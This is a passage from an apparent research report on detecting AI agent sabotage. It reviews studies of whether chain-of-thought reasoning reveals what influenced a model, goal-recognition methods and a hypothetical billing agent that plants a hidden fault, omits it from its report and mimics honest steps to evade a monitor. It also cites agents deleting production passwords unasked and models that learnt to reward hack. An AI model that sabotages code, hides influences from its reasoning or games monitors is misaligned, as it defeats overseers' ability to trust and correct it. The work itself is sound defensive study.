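Suppose that *p*₁₁ is 0.50, *p*₀₁ is 0.38 and the articulation rate is 0.02. The model gives 500 correct diagnoses in a thousand runs with the attribute and 380 in a thousand runs without it. The attribute therefore influences at least 120 of the 500, so *R* = 120/500 = 0.24. The model gives the attribute as a reason in 2 per cent of the 500, or 10 traces. *M* is 10/120, or about 0.08, so even on the lowest estimate of the influence, the model mentions the attribute about a twelfth as often as it should.

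The true figure could be worse, because *R* is a minimum. For example, a model might rely on one laboratory value whenever that value is available, and always get the diagnosis right. Without the value, it might still get half the diagnoses right from other evidence. *R* would then be 0.5, although the value influenced every diagnosis. The calculation assumes that the model reaches the answer independently of the attribute no more often when the attribute is present than when it is missing.

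A high *M* is less informative than a low one, because a model that gave every attribute as a reason in every trace would score a perfect 1. OpenAI's score would penalise a monitor for accepting those reasons, but Bürger and colleagues have no equivalent correction because their experiment cannot show that an attribute had no influence on a particular answer.

Bürger and colleagues only require a model to mention key factors, not every slight effect on its computation. They assume that an attribute is a key factor if it raises the probability of the answer by more than 8 percentage points. This cut-off is reasonable, but they acknowledge that an attribute might have a total effect of that size just by repeatedly tipping close decisions. They use one batch of a thousand traces to select the cases with large effects and a separate batch to calculate the score. Using the same batch for both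 would have tended to select cases in which chance had exaggerated the effect, making *M* too low.

### Diagnoses that depended on unmentioned facts

Bürger and colleagues applied the method to four small and medium-sized open models on tasks with many possible answers. In one task, the model had to assign patients from 1980s hospital records to one of ten thyroid conditions, using 22 attributes such as age, medication and hormone levels. For the Level 1 score, they kept only cases in which the chain of thought was necessary by their 1 per cent criterion, so it could not have been a justification for an answer the model already had.

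Another language model judged whether each trace used an attribute in its reasoning or only restated it. This distinction matters because models often begin by copying out the patient's details. The researchers labelled some traces by hand and agreed with the judge on 93 to 95 per cent of labels. They also checked a sample of the apparent omissions and found no mistakes.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of Qwen3-8B's correct diagnoses, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 per cent. That field might add only a sentence saying that there was no query about the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The model almost never gave either attribute as a reason, so *M* was close to zero for both. On a second medical task, with 48 possible diseases, it also left out much of the influence of age and sex.

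The percentages are averages over patient cases in which the attribute had an effect above the cut-off, so they do not measure how often a patient's sex affects diagnoses in general. The largest model had 31 billion parameters, well below the size of leading systems. Even at that size, the experiments took about 5,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The experiments are still good evidence that a model can need its chain of thought and yet leave out of it something that influenced the answer.

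Bürger and colleagues then tested whether the thyroid results could be explained by a single silent step after the written work, as in their example of the patient's age. They took traces that the model had written without seeing the attribute, stopped each at 20 points, and forced an answer each time to find the earliest point after which the model's preferred answer no longer changed. At that point they added the attribute to the prompt, kept the model's internal record of its reasoning unchanged, and asked for the answer again.

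Adding the patient's sex only at the end changed the answer about 7 per cent as much as including it from the start. For the thyroxine query, the figure was about 14 per cent. If the model had been able to apply these attributes separately at the end, adding them there would have changed the answer about as much as including them from the start. Most of the influence therefore entered while the model was reasoning, which puts these cases at Level 2 or above. The test covered only one of the ten conditions and 13 or 14 patient cases per attribute.

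This is more troubling for monitoring than an unstated final step, because the attribute affected the result through reasoning that the model needed, yet the judge found no statement of its influence. Bürger and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The attribute may subtly bias the reasoning. The model may use it implicitly, for example by comparing a hormone level with the normal range for men without saying so. Or the model may reason about the attribute internally and leave this out of the text. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and the second is fairly innocent, since a doctor might do the same.

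All three are possible in the billing job. If the comment about currency conversion made the agent slightly more inclined to drop currency tests whenever there was a tie, each choice in its derivation would still be correct. The company would have to notice a pattern across many choices, which might be too weak to detect in one run.

### Influences that nobody told the model to hide

Bürger and colleagues removed facts relevant to the diagnosis, whereas Duzan and Stickland added details that should not have mattered. Duzan and Stickland call an influence explicit if the prompt tells the model to act on it and conceal it, and implicit if the prompt merely contains it.

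In one prompt, a user choosing between two email services mentions in passing that the company behind one of them lobbies against open-source projects. In the explicit version, the user has chosen the other service for that reason and asks the model to keep its reasoning to practical matters. The researchers tested seven reasoning models in four settings: everyday choices like this one; ratings of essays, job candidates, medical cases and poems; hard exam questions preceded by examples whose correct answers followed a pattern; and programming tasks in which the model chose a software library. They gave a monitor based on GPT-5 the reasoning to read and the exact detail to look for.

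The table gives the percentage of changed choices, ratings or answers in which the monitor detected the influence.

| Setting | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, with a guidance prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62 | 16 | 5 |
| Ratings | 68 | 57 | 25 |
| Hard exam questions | 60 | 19 | Not tested |
| Choice of software library | 94 | 93 | 57 |

Models often revealed an influence they had been told to conceal, because they wrote about the instruction in their reasoning. When they were not told to conceal it, detection fell sharply in two settings. The 19 per cent detection rate on the exam questions comes mostly from Grok 3 Mini, for which the monitor detected 75 per cent of changed answers. For the other six models, the monitor detected an average of 5 per cent.

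A guidance prompt is an instruction that a developer might add with good intentions. The one for everyday choices told the model to focus on price, timing, convenience and features. It barely reduced how often the irrelevant detail changed the model's choice, but it cut detection to 5 per cent. If the billing company told its agent to focus on the tests and disregard background remarks, the agent might stop mentioning the remarks but still act on them.

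The table somewhat exaggerates the advantage of explicit influence, because the monitor often flagged models that discussed the instruction and then ignored it. In everyday choices, it correctly cleared 61 per cent of unchanged cases under explicit influence and 97 per cent under implicit influence. On the score that also counts correct clearances, the monitor still did better under explicit influence in everyday choices (0.49 against 0.16), but its scores for ratings were nearly equal (0.50 and 0.49).

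A poor monitor does not seem to explain the misses. Duzan and Stickland rescored three of the settings with other judges and other instructions, for five monitors in all. Even when a catch by any of the five counted as detection, the rate for implicit everyday choices rose only to 27 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for explicit ones. However, the Claude models' traces were summaries, which may have left out mentions that were in the original reasoning.

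### When using the influence took several steps

A model can easily take a remark about lobbying into account without mentioning it in its reasoning, so Duzan and Stickland made some of the details harder to use. Instead of saying that an airline's parent company had underpaid its staff, for example, a prompt might say that the airline operated under licence from one company, which contracted its ground handling to another, which had been fined for withholding overtime pay. The real chains were longer, and the researchers scattered their links through the prompt. They also placed a similar misdeed near the competing option without connecting the two, so the model had to trace the chain to know which option a misdeed counted against.

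On everyday choices, detection rose from 12 to 51 per cent. The 12 differs from the 16 in the table because the researchers could turn only some of the details into chains. Detection rose from 6 to 76 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, but only from 31 to 33 for Grok 3 Mini. It hardly changed in the software setting, where it was already high.

The rise is large and supports what Emmons, Jenner and their co-authors argue, that an influence becomes visible when the model has to reason about it. But the monitor still missed about half the changed choices, whereas in their experiments almost no influences went unmentioned.

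Part of the difference may be that some models could still solve the task without writing out their reasoning. The researchers tested this by asking models which option connected to which misdeed, in pairs of questions where guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. With chains of six links, three models scored at least 95 per cent when they could reason in writing and between 35 and 48 per cent when they could not. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15 links, and still got 50 to 62 per cent right without written reasoning. For Grok 3 Mini and one other model, the researchers assumed that six links were enough. By Bürger and colleagues' strict standard, the written reasoning was helpful in these cases but often not necessary.

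The experiment does not test another possible explanation. Finding out which airline had the underpaid workers took many steps, but counting this against the airline may have taken only one. A model could write out every step of identifying the airline and then recommend the other one, citing price. The monitor would see the fact about the workers but no sign that it had decided the recommendation.

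### How much planning a purpose needs

The billing job also divides into long work and a quick choice. In the chain-of-ownership experiment, the difficult work pointed to the influence of the airline's labour record, because a model that ignored the record had no reason to trace the chain. But the billing agent has to build its matrix whatever it intends to do, so a monitor that found the whole derivation would have less evidence of the agent's purpose than one that found a model tracing an airline's contractors.

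Bürger and colleagues nevertheless expect the chain of thought to become monitorable at Level 3.*m* if *m* is large enough. They think it very likely that the experiments with complex hints by Emmons, Jenner and their co-authors were at this level, which would explain why monitors did so well there. If so, a monitor could miss a quick decision to exploit row 6 and still catch an agent that had to plan how to get a fault past a reviewer and delay the fault's effects. The prediction may fail if developers train a model against its monitor, if the model can control its chain of thought well, or if its reasoning becomes unreadable.

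This hypothesis is plausible and fits the results so far, but nobody has established how large *m* has to be, and Bürger and colleagues have not measured the level of any dangerous behaviour. The threshold probably also varies between models, since Sonnet and Opus needed longer chains than the weaker models before their performance without reasoning dropped. Bounds on opaque serial depth do not translate into a number of planning steps. In the billing job, the assigned work supplies much of the planning, and the rest might be too short to reach any threshold at which the hypothesis predicts success.

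All of this evidence comes from benign substitutes for sabotage. A patient's sex affects an answer, and a remark about an airline is a reason to choose another one, but neither is an aim the model pursues over time. A real saboteur might be easier to catch because it has to keep returning to its plan, or harder because it has a reason to write carefully. Duzan and Stickland point out that even the encouraging results for explicit influence come from models told to act deceptively, with no real reason to deceive. They call for tests on models whose training has given them a harmful tendency. In their own preliminary test, detection fell during training for one model that had learnt to reward hack.

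### Why these experiments cannot label a single trace

To adapt the method to its own agent, the company could run the job many times both with and without the comment about currency conversion in the code, and count how often the shortened suite leaves the currency code thinly covered. If the comment made such suites more common, *R* would give the minimum share of them that the comment had influenced. The company could compare this share with how often the agent mentioned the comment as a reason, to learn whether the agent tends to write down this sort of influence.

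It would still not know whether the comment had influenced any particular suite. In the worked example, the attribute influenced at least 120 of the 500 correct diagnoses, but the experiment doesn't identify which ones. Even the 10 diagnoses whose traces mentioned the attribute might not be among them.

Bürger and colleagues explain why removing the attribute from one trace's prompt and seeing whether the answer changes does not work as a test. A language model usually chooses each token at random from a range of likely ones, so its answer can change between runs even if the prompt stays the same. Repeating the same random choices does not solve the problem, because removing a sentence slightly alters the probabilities of later tokens, and one different token early in the reasoning can change everything after it. The answer may therefore change even though the model treated the missing sentence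 as irrelevant.

The method can give contradictory results. Two runs with different random numbers may produce identical chains of thought when the attribute is present. If only one run reaches a new answer after the researchers remove the attribute, the test will label that run's trace as influenced and the other as uninfluenced.

Bürger and colleagues therefore make claims only about whole distributions of traces, and suggest that methods for examining a model's internal computation might one day settle individual cases. For now, a thousand reruns could show that the comment makes the billing agent more likely to neglect the currency code, but not whether the comment affected the suite that the agent has already delivered.

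## Sorting steps by the purposes they could serve

A thousand reruns are expensive, and the company still has to judge the one suite that was delivered. It can learn more about that suite by comparing the steps in the agent's trace with the steps that different purposes would have required. The monitor lists the agent's plausible purposes, writes a plan for each, and marks every step in the trace as shared or distinguishing. A distinguishing step is much more likely under one purpose than under another. The monitor should write the plans before studying the trace, because a reader who already suspects sabotage can find a sinister use for almost any step.

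### Writing out the rival plans

In the billing job, the agent might only want to shorten the suite as asked, or it might also want to find a fault it can put into the billing code unnoticed. A saboteur would still have to deliver a working suite, since a bad one would make the company look more closely. Its plan therefore includes nearly everything an honest agent would do. The table assumes a full-sized matrix with many empty rows, including row 6.

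| Step in the trace | To shorten the suite | To plant a fault as well | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs every test on every faulty copy | Needed | Needed | Shared |
| Searches for a short list of tests | Needed | Needed as cover | Shared |
| Prints the faults that no test catches | Optional | Needed in some form | Weakly distinguishing |
| Reports all of those faults | Likely | Unlikely, since the company would write tests for them | Distinguishing, in favour of honesty |
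| Reports all of them except fault 6 | Only by mistake | Likely | Distinguishing |
| Puts fault 6 into the live billing code | Only by accident | Needed | Distinguishing |

Printing the uncaught faults is a dual-use step, but it is still slight evidence of sabotage. A saboteur has to find these faults somehow, while an honest agent can shorten the suite without looking at them, so over many traces the step would be somewhat more common in sabotage. The evidence is weak because a conscientious agent prints the same list to report it.

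The marks also depend on how much detail the monitor records about each step. If it records only that the agent wrote a report on uncaught faults, the step looks shared. Recording which faults the report covers would reveal any omission.

Malware analysts have long had the same difficulty. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of actions that fit both an attack and ordinary administration. A program may create a scheduled task to survive a restart or to automate routine work. It may write files as part of a ransom scheme or to keep data at hand, and it may upload data to a cloud folder to steal it or to back it up.

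More detail sometimes resolves the ambiguity. An upload to the company's own backup account is less worrying than the same upload to an account that nobody recognises. Detail helps less when the harmful action looks exactly like a legitimate one, as it might when an agent approves a transaction or suppresses an alert. Aonzo and colleagues think this may make agents harder to judge than malware. They also think agents may be harder to judge because nobody can reliably infer from an agent's tool calls what it has learnt about its surroundings.

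Defenders often compare how a program behaves in an analysis environment with how it behaves on a real machine, but the program may be hiding something on the real machine too. The analysts concluded that failing to find evidence of something does not show that it is absent, especially when the subject can adapt to being watched.

This is slightly too strong if taken literally. Suppose that 30 per cent of saboteurs would take some revealing step, and 1 per cent of honest agents would. A saboteur is then 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71, times as likely as an honest agent to produce a trace without the step. The step's absence is therefore weak evidence of honesty, and that evidence disappears as saboteurs learn to leave the step out.

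### Comparing the cost of the steps under each goal

Goal recognition is the field of AI research that infers an agent's goal from its actions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines the observer's task as identifying the agent's true goal from a finite list of candidates. The observer is also given the initial state, a description of the possible actions and their effects, and the actions the agent took, in order.

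Traditional methods match observed actions against a library of known plans. Many newer ones use planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a given goal. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) summarises the principle that a goal is more likely if the observed actions fit an optimal or near-optimal plan for reaching it.

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, turned this principle into probabilities. For each goal *G* and sequence of observed steps *O*, a planner finds the lowest cost of reaching *G* by a plan that includes *O*, and the lowest cost by a plan that does not. The difference between them is

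Δ(*G*, *O*) = cost(*G* with *O*) − cost(*G* without *O*).

Ramírez and Geffner then assume that

P(*O* | *G*) / P(not *O* | *G*) = exp(−β × Δ(*G*, *O*)),

where β is a positive number that is larger for agents with a stronger preference for cheap plans. The more an agent would have gone out of its way by taking the observed steps to a goal, the less likely those steps are under that goal.

In their main example, an agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid and heads for one of six cells, marked A to F. Horizontal and vertical moves have length 1, and diagonal moves have length √2. After six steps, the shortest route to A that includes the path so far has a length of about 11.2, while the shortest that does not include it has a length of about 8.1, a difference of 3.2. For C the difference is only 0.8. If β is 1, the observed steps have a probability of about 0.04 under goal A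 and 0.30 under goal C, so they favour C by about 7.5 to 1. After 11 steps E is the only likely goal, and the agent does reach it.

Checking only whether the steps fit an efficient plan for each goal can miss evidence, because it ignores plans that leave those steps out. In a variation on the example, suppose the agent cannot move diagonally and its first move is up. All three possible goals lie above it, but only M is directly overhead. Moving up first is efficient for all three goals, yet it still favours M, because an agent heading for M had no equally efficient alternative, whereas one heading for either of the others could have started by moving sideways.

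When every plan for a goal includes the observed steps, an agent pursuing that goal is certain to take them. This is roughly true of the matrix. If the agent cannot safely shorten the suite without building one, it will build one whether it has the honest goal of shortening the suite or also intends to plant a fault. Observing hours of this work therefore doesn't change the relative probability of the two goals.

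Ramírez and Geffner tested their method on samples of actions from plans for a hidden goal. On an intrusion detection problem with 15 possible goals, the method always ranked the true goal first or tied for first when given 10 per cent of the actions, with an average of 1.8 goals in the top spot. On a puzzle about stacking lettered blocks into one of 20 words, the same share of actions left an average of 6 goals tied for first, probably because plans for similar words overlap. These results may overstate how well the method would work for monitoring, because a sample can include actions from late in a plan, which a monitor following a job as it happens would not yet have seen.

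Running a planner twice for every goal is slow. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, look instead for landmarks, which are actions or conditions that no plan for a goal can avoid. One of their methods also weights each landmark by how unique it is to a goal. In their example, the blocks might spell RED, BED or SAD. Putting E on D is necessary for both RED and BED, so it counts only against SAD. Putting R on E is necessary only for RED, so it gets more weight.

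The matrix is a landmark for both the honest agent and the saboteur, but putting a fault into the live billing code is a landmark only for the saboteur. A monitor with little time should therefore look for that step first.

### The longest opening that two purposes share

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, ask how long an agent can act before its goal becomes clear. Their measure is worst-case distinctiveness, the length of the longest opening sequence of steps that two goals share. Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, write it for a pair of goals as

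wcd(*G*′, *G*″) = max {*n* : some opening of *n* steps belongs to both a plan in Π′ and a plan in Π″},

where Π′ and Π″ are the sets of plans that the agent might follow for each goal. Keren and colleagues initially consider only optimal plans. When there are more than two goals, the figure for the whole environment is the highest for any pair.

Their example is an airport hall with domestic gates on one side of the far end and international gates on the other. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn toward one set of gates, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. This is the worst case because a passenger may also turn immediately, which shows sooner which gates they are heading for.

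For the billing job, the two plans might look like this.

| Step | Honest agent | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the billing code and its tests | The same |
| 2 | Makes copies of the program with one fault each | The same |
| 3 | Runs every test on every copy | The same |
| 4 | Records the results in the matrix | The same |
| 5 | Searches for a short list of tests | The same |
| 6 | Installs the short suite | The same |
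| 7 | Reports the uncaught faults | Puts one of them into the billing code |
| 8 | Writes tests for them | Describes the edit as routine maintenance |

Both plans have eight steps and share the first six, so their worst-case distinctiveness is 6. A monitor, however capable, cannot distinguish the agents by their first six steps alone, but it can after the seventh. The plans overlap even more when measured by time, because the shared steps take hours and the edit takes seconds.

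Keren and colleagues prove that the shared opening can never be longer than the optimal plan for whichever goal takes fewer steps. It reaches that length when the whole plan is also the start of a plan for the other goal. In the billing job, this would happen if an honest agent stopped after installing the short suite, and its finished work would then look exactly like a partly completed sabotage.

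### Changing the job so that purposes diverge sooner

Goal recognition design means changing an environment so that agents reveal their goals earlier. In the airport, one barrier in front of the entrance makes passengers turn left or right immediately. This cuts the worst-case distinctiveness from 4 to 0 without lengthening anyone's shortest route.

The billing company could make a similar change by planting the faults and running the tests itself. It would give the agent a matrix with numbered rows, no descriptions of the faults and no rows for faults that every test misses. An honest agent could still do its job, since it only needs to know which tests catch the faults that the current suite catches. The shared opening would shrink to three steps: reading the matrix, finding a short list and installing it. A saboteur would have to plant and test its own faults to find one that passes. An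 honest agent with a finished matrix has little reason to do this, so a monitor would have more to notice. The company would still have the uncaught faults in its records and could write tests for them.

An easier change would be to ask the agent for a complete list of uncaught faults as soon as it has built the matrix. A saboteur that wanted to keep fault 6 for itself would then have to leave it off the list at step 5, instead of revealing itself only at step 7. The company could check the list against the matrix.

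Changes to a job can also make purposes harder to tell apart. On a grid laid out much like the airport, Pozanco and colleagues removed four actions so that the agent had to take four steps before it could reveal its goal. They did this for privacy, but a company could get the same result by accident. If it told the agent to return only the short suite, an honest agent would stop reporting uncaught faults, and the monitor would lose the step that counts most in the agent's favour.

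The single barrier works less well if the observer cannot see every step. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) describes a later version of the airport in which some of the floor has no sensors. A passenger can then take one unseen step past the barrier before revealing anything. Adding a sensor next to the entrance prevents this. The billing company would have a similar gap if it logged the agent's chain of thought but not the output of the agent's scripts. An observer can also act to learn more. For example, a monitor could open a file or rerun a script when a step is unclear. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) criticises earlier work for assuming an observer that cannot change its own state to recognise goals better.

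These figures all assume that agents take efficient routes. If passengers may waste up to two steps, the worst-case distinctiveness of the airport rises to 6. The single barrier then makes no difference, and it takes three barriers to reduce the figure to 0. Keren and colleagues consider agents that waste steps naively and agents that do so deliberately, by starting along an efficient route to a different goal.

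The billing saboteur could use this trick by reporting the uncaught faults and writing tests for them, leaving out only fault 6, before touching the billing code. To a monitor that described steps as coarsely as the table does, the saboteur's plan would then match the honest plan for eight steps instead of six, and the honest plan has only eight steps.

A limit on wasted steps describes people poorly, because they often depart from the best plan in systematic ways. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) therefore let their method use a model trained on human behaviour. In experiments with human participants, the environments designed with this method made the participants' goals easier to recognise. The company could likewise base its honest plan on records of how its agent does jobs that offer no opportunity for sabotage,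 instead of assuming that an honest agent always takes the shortest route.

### How far one step should move the odds

The likelihood ratio of a step is the probability that a saboteur would take it divided by the probability that an honest agent would. Multiplying the odds of sabotage before the step by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose the odds are 1 to 10,000 before anyone reads the trace. The six shared steps each have a ratio of 1, so the odds are still 1 to 10,000 after all six, and would be after any number of such steps.

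Now suppose that the agent's report leaves out one of the uncaught faults, which 80 per cent of saboteurs and 20 per cent of honest agents would do. This step has a ratio of 4. The agent also picks a short list that covers the currency code thinly, which 60 per cent of saboteurs and 20 per cent of honest agents would do, for a ratio of 3. If the steps are independent, the odds become

(1 / 10,000) × 4 × 3 = 12 / 10,000.

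Sabotage is twelve times as likely as before, but its probability is still only about 0.12 per cent. It would take seven independent steps, each with a ratio of 4, to make it more likely than not.

*Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) explains its conclusions about an agent's goal using the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Weights are added rather than multiplied, which some people find easier. In base 10, a shared step weighs 0, and the two distinguishing steps weigh 0.60 and 0.48. Their total of 1.08 is well short of the 4 needed to bring odds of 1 to 10,000 up to even.

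One step can outweigh all of this if it is unusual enough. Suppose half of saboteurs put an uncaught fault into the live code during the job, and an honest agent does so by accident once in a million jobs. The likelihood ratio is 500,000, which alone would turn odds of 1 to 10,000 into odds of 50 to 1 in favour of sabotage.

The percentages are invented, because measuring real ones would require traces whose purpose is already known. Rough guesses are still useful, because the monitor has to consider how often an honest agent would do the same thing to make them.

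### Carelessness as a rival explanation

An honest agent can leave a fault out of its report by mistake, and language models make many mistakes. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects incidents from public sources, describes distinguishing scheming from malfunction as perhaps the most fundamental problem in interpreting its data. A coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete may be pursuing its own aim, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. The study's scoring rules penalise incidents for which a mundane explanation is at least as plausible as scheming, and its classifier is instructed to assume an ordinary error when it is uncertain.

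Carelessness can be included in the calculation as a separate explanation. Suppose the agent is careless in 1,250 of the 10,000 honest jobs.

| Kind of job | Number of jobs | Leaves a fault out | Picks the thin list | Expected to do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and careful | 8,750 | 10% | 16% | 140 |
| Honest and careless | 1,250 | 90% | 48% | 540 |
| Sabotage | 1 | 80% | 60% | 0.48 |

Honest agents as a whole still do each step in 20 per cent of jobs, so the ratios of 4 and 3 are still correct. But multiplying them now gives the wrong answer, because carelessness makes both steps more likely and they therefore tend to occur together. Honest agents do both in 680 jobs, rather than the 400 expected if the steps were independent. The odds of sabotage after both steps are therefore 0.48 to 680, or about 7 to 10,000 instead of 12 to 10,000.

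Carelessness accounts for 540 of those 680 jobs, so it is more than a thousand times as likely as sabotage. Careless agents leave out a fault slightly more often than saboteurs do, so the omission is not evidence of sabotage over carelessness. A monitor that compares sabotage only with competent honest work will repeatedly mistake poor work for sabotage.

The best way to tell a careless agent from a saboteur is to look at where the mistakes fall. Suppose 40 rows are empty and the report leaves out one of them. A careless agent might have missed any of the 40, whereas a saboteur would leave out the one it meant to use. If the missing fault later appears in the billing code, there was only about a 1 in 40 chance that a careless agent would have left out that row. This assumes that careless agents miss rows at random. If the agent always drops the last row of a long list, and the missing fault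 was in the last row, the match is much weaker evidence of sabotage. The company can check for this habit by giving the agent other long lists on which it has nothing to gain.

*Scheming in the wild* predicts that ordinary mistakes will become a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour as models become more capable. But it notes that current models' capabilities are still uneven, and that the line between being bad at following instructions and pursuing different goals is blurred. An agent that processes thousands of rows correctly could therefore still have missed one by accident.

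### Goals that behaviour leaves open

The true purpose may not be on the monitor's list. The billing agent could be trying to finish quickly, hide an earlier mistake or obey an instruction planted in a code comment. Ramírez and Geffner's method divides all the probability among the goals it starts with, so one of them can look convincing merely because the others fit worse. An earlier, stricter version of their method would have wrongly rejected all six goals in the grid example, because the agent's path was not optimal for any of them. But a method that can reject every goal gives some warning when the list is incomplete. A monitor should therefore also check how well its best candidate fits, and separately examine any steps that no assigned purpose explains.

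*What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021) identifies 20 assumptions that goal recognition researchers frequently make, often without stating them. By default, they assume that the agent has a single goal that never changes, is unaware of the observer or unaffected by it, and shares the observer's view of what each action costs. An AI agent could violate all of these assumptions. It might have no harmful purpose until it encounters row 6, in which case even perfect knowledge of its purpose during the first four steps would not help the monitor. It might also behave differently because it knows about the monitor.

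It is easy to overlook that an agent can be efficient by its own standards and still look irrational to someone who measures efficiency differently. Three hours of extra tests are expensive for the company, but the agent may need only one command to start them. The company might then infer a lot about the agent's purpose from a choice that took it almost no effort.

Efficient behaviour can also be harder to interpret than inefficient behaviour. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* cites experiments in which people often recognised the goal of a movement quickly and correctly when it was far from optimal, and took longer when it was optimal.

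A more fundamental problem comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function scores each action the agent could take in each situation, and so represents what the agent is trying to achieve. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. One of them is a reward of zero for everything, because it makes all behaviour equally good. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that no number of experiments can rule out this explanation.

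Researchers can rule out many other explanations by watching the agent in more situations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites work that reduced the ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks. But researchers also need a model of how the agent turns its goals into actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out, for several standard models, exactly how an agent's behaviour can differ from the model without making the inferred reward wrong.

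Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who does not know how competent the agent is. They describe an agent by its reward function *R* and its planner *p*, which converts a reward function into behaviour. If π is the observed behaviour, any pair with *p*(*R*) = π is a possible explanation. Every reward function belongs to at least one such pair, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

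They then define an inverted planner −*p*, which treats every reward function as its opposite, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). It follows that

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

An agent that competently pursues one goal therefore behaves exactly like an agent that wants the opposite and gets everything backwards. In the billing job, a skilled saboteur is indistinguishable from an honest agent whose every attempt to protect the code damages it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the second explanation can't be rejected as contrived, because it only adds two minus signs and so is about as simple as the first. They also argue that watching the agent in more environments may not show which explanation is right.

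The result is less damaging for the company than it sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. A company that knew this could keep the agent away from code it would damage, without knowing whether the agent was malicious or inept. The company's problem is that it has seen the agent in only a few situations.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires assumptions that observation alone cannot supply, not that it is impossible. For example, the behavioural test of intention by Ward and colleagues assumes that an agent will change course once somebody has secured the outcome it wanted. The company could assume that an agent able to read 39 empty rows correctly can also read the fortieth. This is sensible for most software, but a language model's errors can be erratic. If they are, a missing row 6 is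 much weaker evidence that the agent left it out on purpose.

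## Checking whether the reasoning goes beyond what the task needs

To sort the steps of a trace by purpose, a monitor first has to think of the possible purposes. It can partly avoid this by looking for excess reasoning, which is reasoning about matters the task, as stated, did not require. If the billing agent works out who approves changes to the currency code, the company can ask why, even if nobody there had thought of a planted rounding fault.

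To check for excess reasoning, the company writes down what the job requires, collects honest solutions to the same job by the same model, and compares the agent's reasoning trace with both. If the trace contains reasoning that neither explains, the company then asks whether the agent would have acted differently later without that reasoning.

### Writing down what the job requires

Someone who has not seen the trace should write the list of task requirements. A person who has watched an agent look up a reviewer can easily think of a reason the task called for it. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, use a language model to judge whether coding agents have exceeded their instructions, and tell it to restate the user's request narrowly before scoring anything. This is good practice, but the judge already has the whole transcript,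 so the agent's actions may still influence how it reads the request.

The list should cover the subjects the agent has to think about, the information and access it needs, and the effort the work should take. Reasoning about subjects the task doesn't require may appear only in the chain of thought. Requests for information or access also appear in the agent's actions, and the company can measure effort by counting.

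| | Required | Excess, but easy to explain | Excess, and harder to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Which tests catch which faults | Why some tests are slow | How closely anyone checks currency changes |
| Information and access | The billing code, its tests and copies to experiment on | Records of past test failures | The name of the person who reviews the currency code |
| Effort | One run of each test on each faulty copy | Repeat runs of tests that give inconsistent results | Dozens of extra runs on the currency code alone |

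The job requires the agent to measure which faults the tests catch, which takes hours, but not to look up who reviews the currency code, which takes seconds. A saboteur could use the reviewer's name to choose a fault that this person is likely to miss, but an honest agent could use it to ask the reviewer before dropping a test.

An agent can take a surplus step without changing anything. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the day's goals. These included calling an airport when nobody had asked it to and reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. A monitor that checked only for unwanted changes would miss the reading of the bank activity, and would miss the reviewer's name for the same reason.

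Whether a step is more than the task needs also depends on how the company words the task. *ScopeBench* (2026) uses tasks that an agent can complete only by breaking a stated limit, but the same actions are permitted when the instructions leave the limit out. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) counts an action as excessive if it is broader than necessary, even when it has the right target. By that standard, if an agent needs to change only one folder of tests, giving itself permission to change the whole program is excessive.

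Whoever writes the list has to decide whether trivial extras count. Lim and Neo had a person check ten of their judge's verdicts on agents whose users had only asked questions. The person disagreed with three, and in all three the agent had edited only comments or documents. Under the judge's rules, any edit counted, but the person had ignored edits that did not affect how the program ran.

### Collecting honest solutions

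Every real agent reasons more than its list of requirements implies. To find out how much extra reasoning is normal, the company can run the job many times on an old copy of its program that it will never use again, and discard any run that produced a bad suite or an incomplete report.

The baseline may still be unreliable. An agent that recognises the copy as old may behave differently from usual, and a saboteur that doesn't recognise it may make the same preparations there as in the real job. If the agent looks at the list of reviewers in every baseline run, doing so will seem normal. The company should therefore compare some of the baseline traces with the list of requirements too.

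The baseline has to come from the same model, because models differ in what they do unasked, and it should also come from the same software around the model. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents 500 harmless jobs and counted how often they did something the user had not authorised. When asked to tidy a folder, three of the four products tested deleted the only copy of some production passwords. With the same model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rate of unauthorised action was 27.7 per cent in Claude Code and 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

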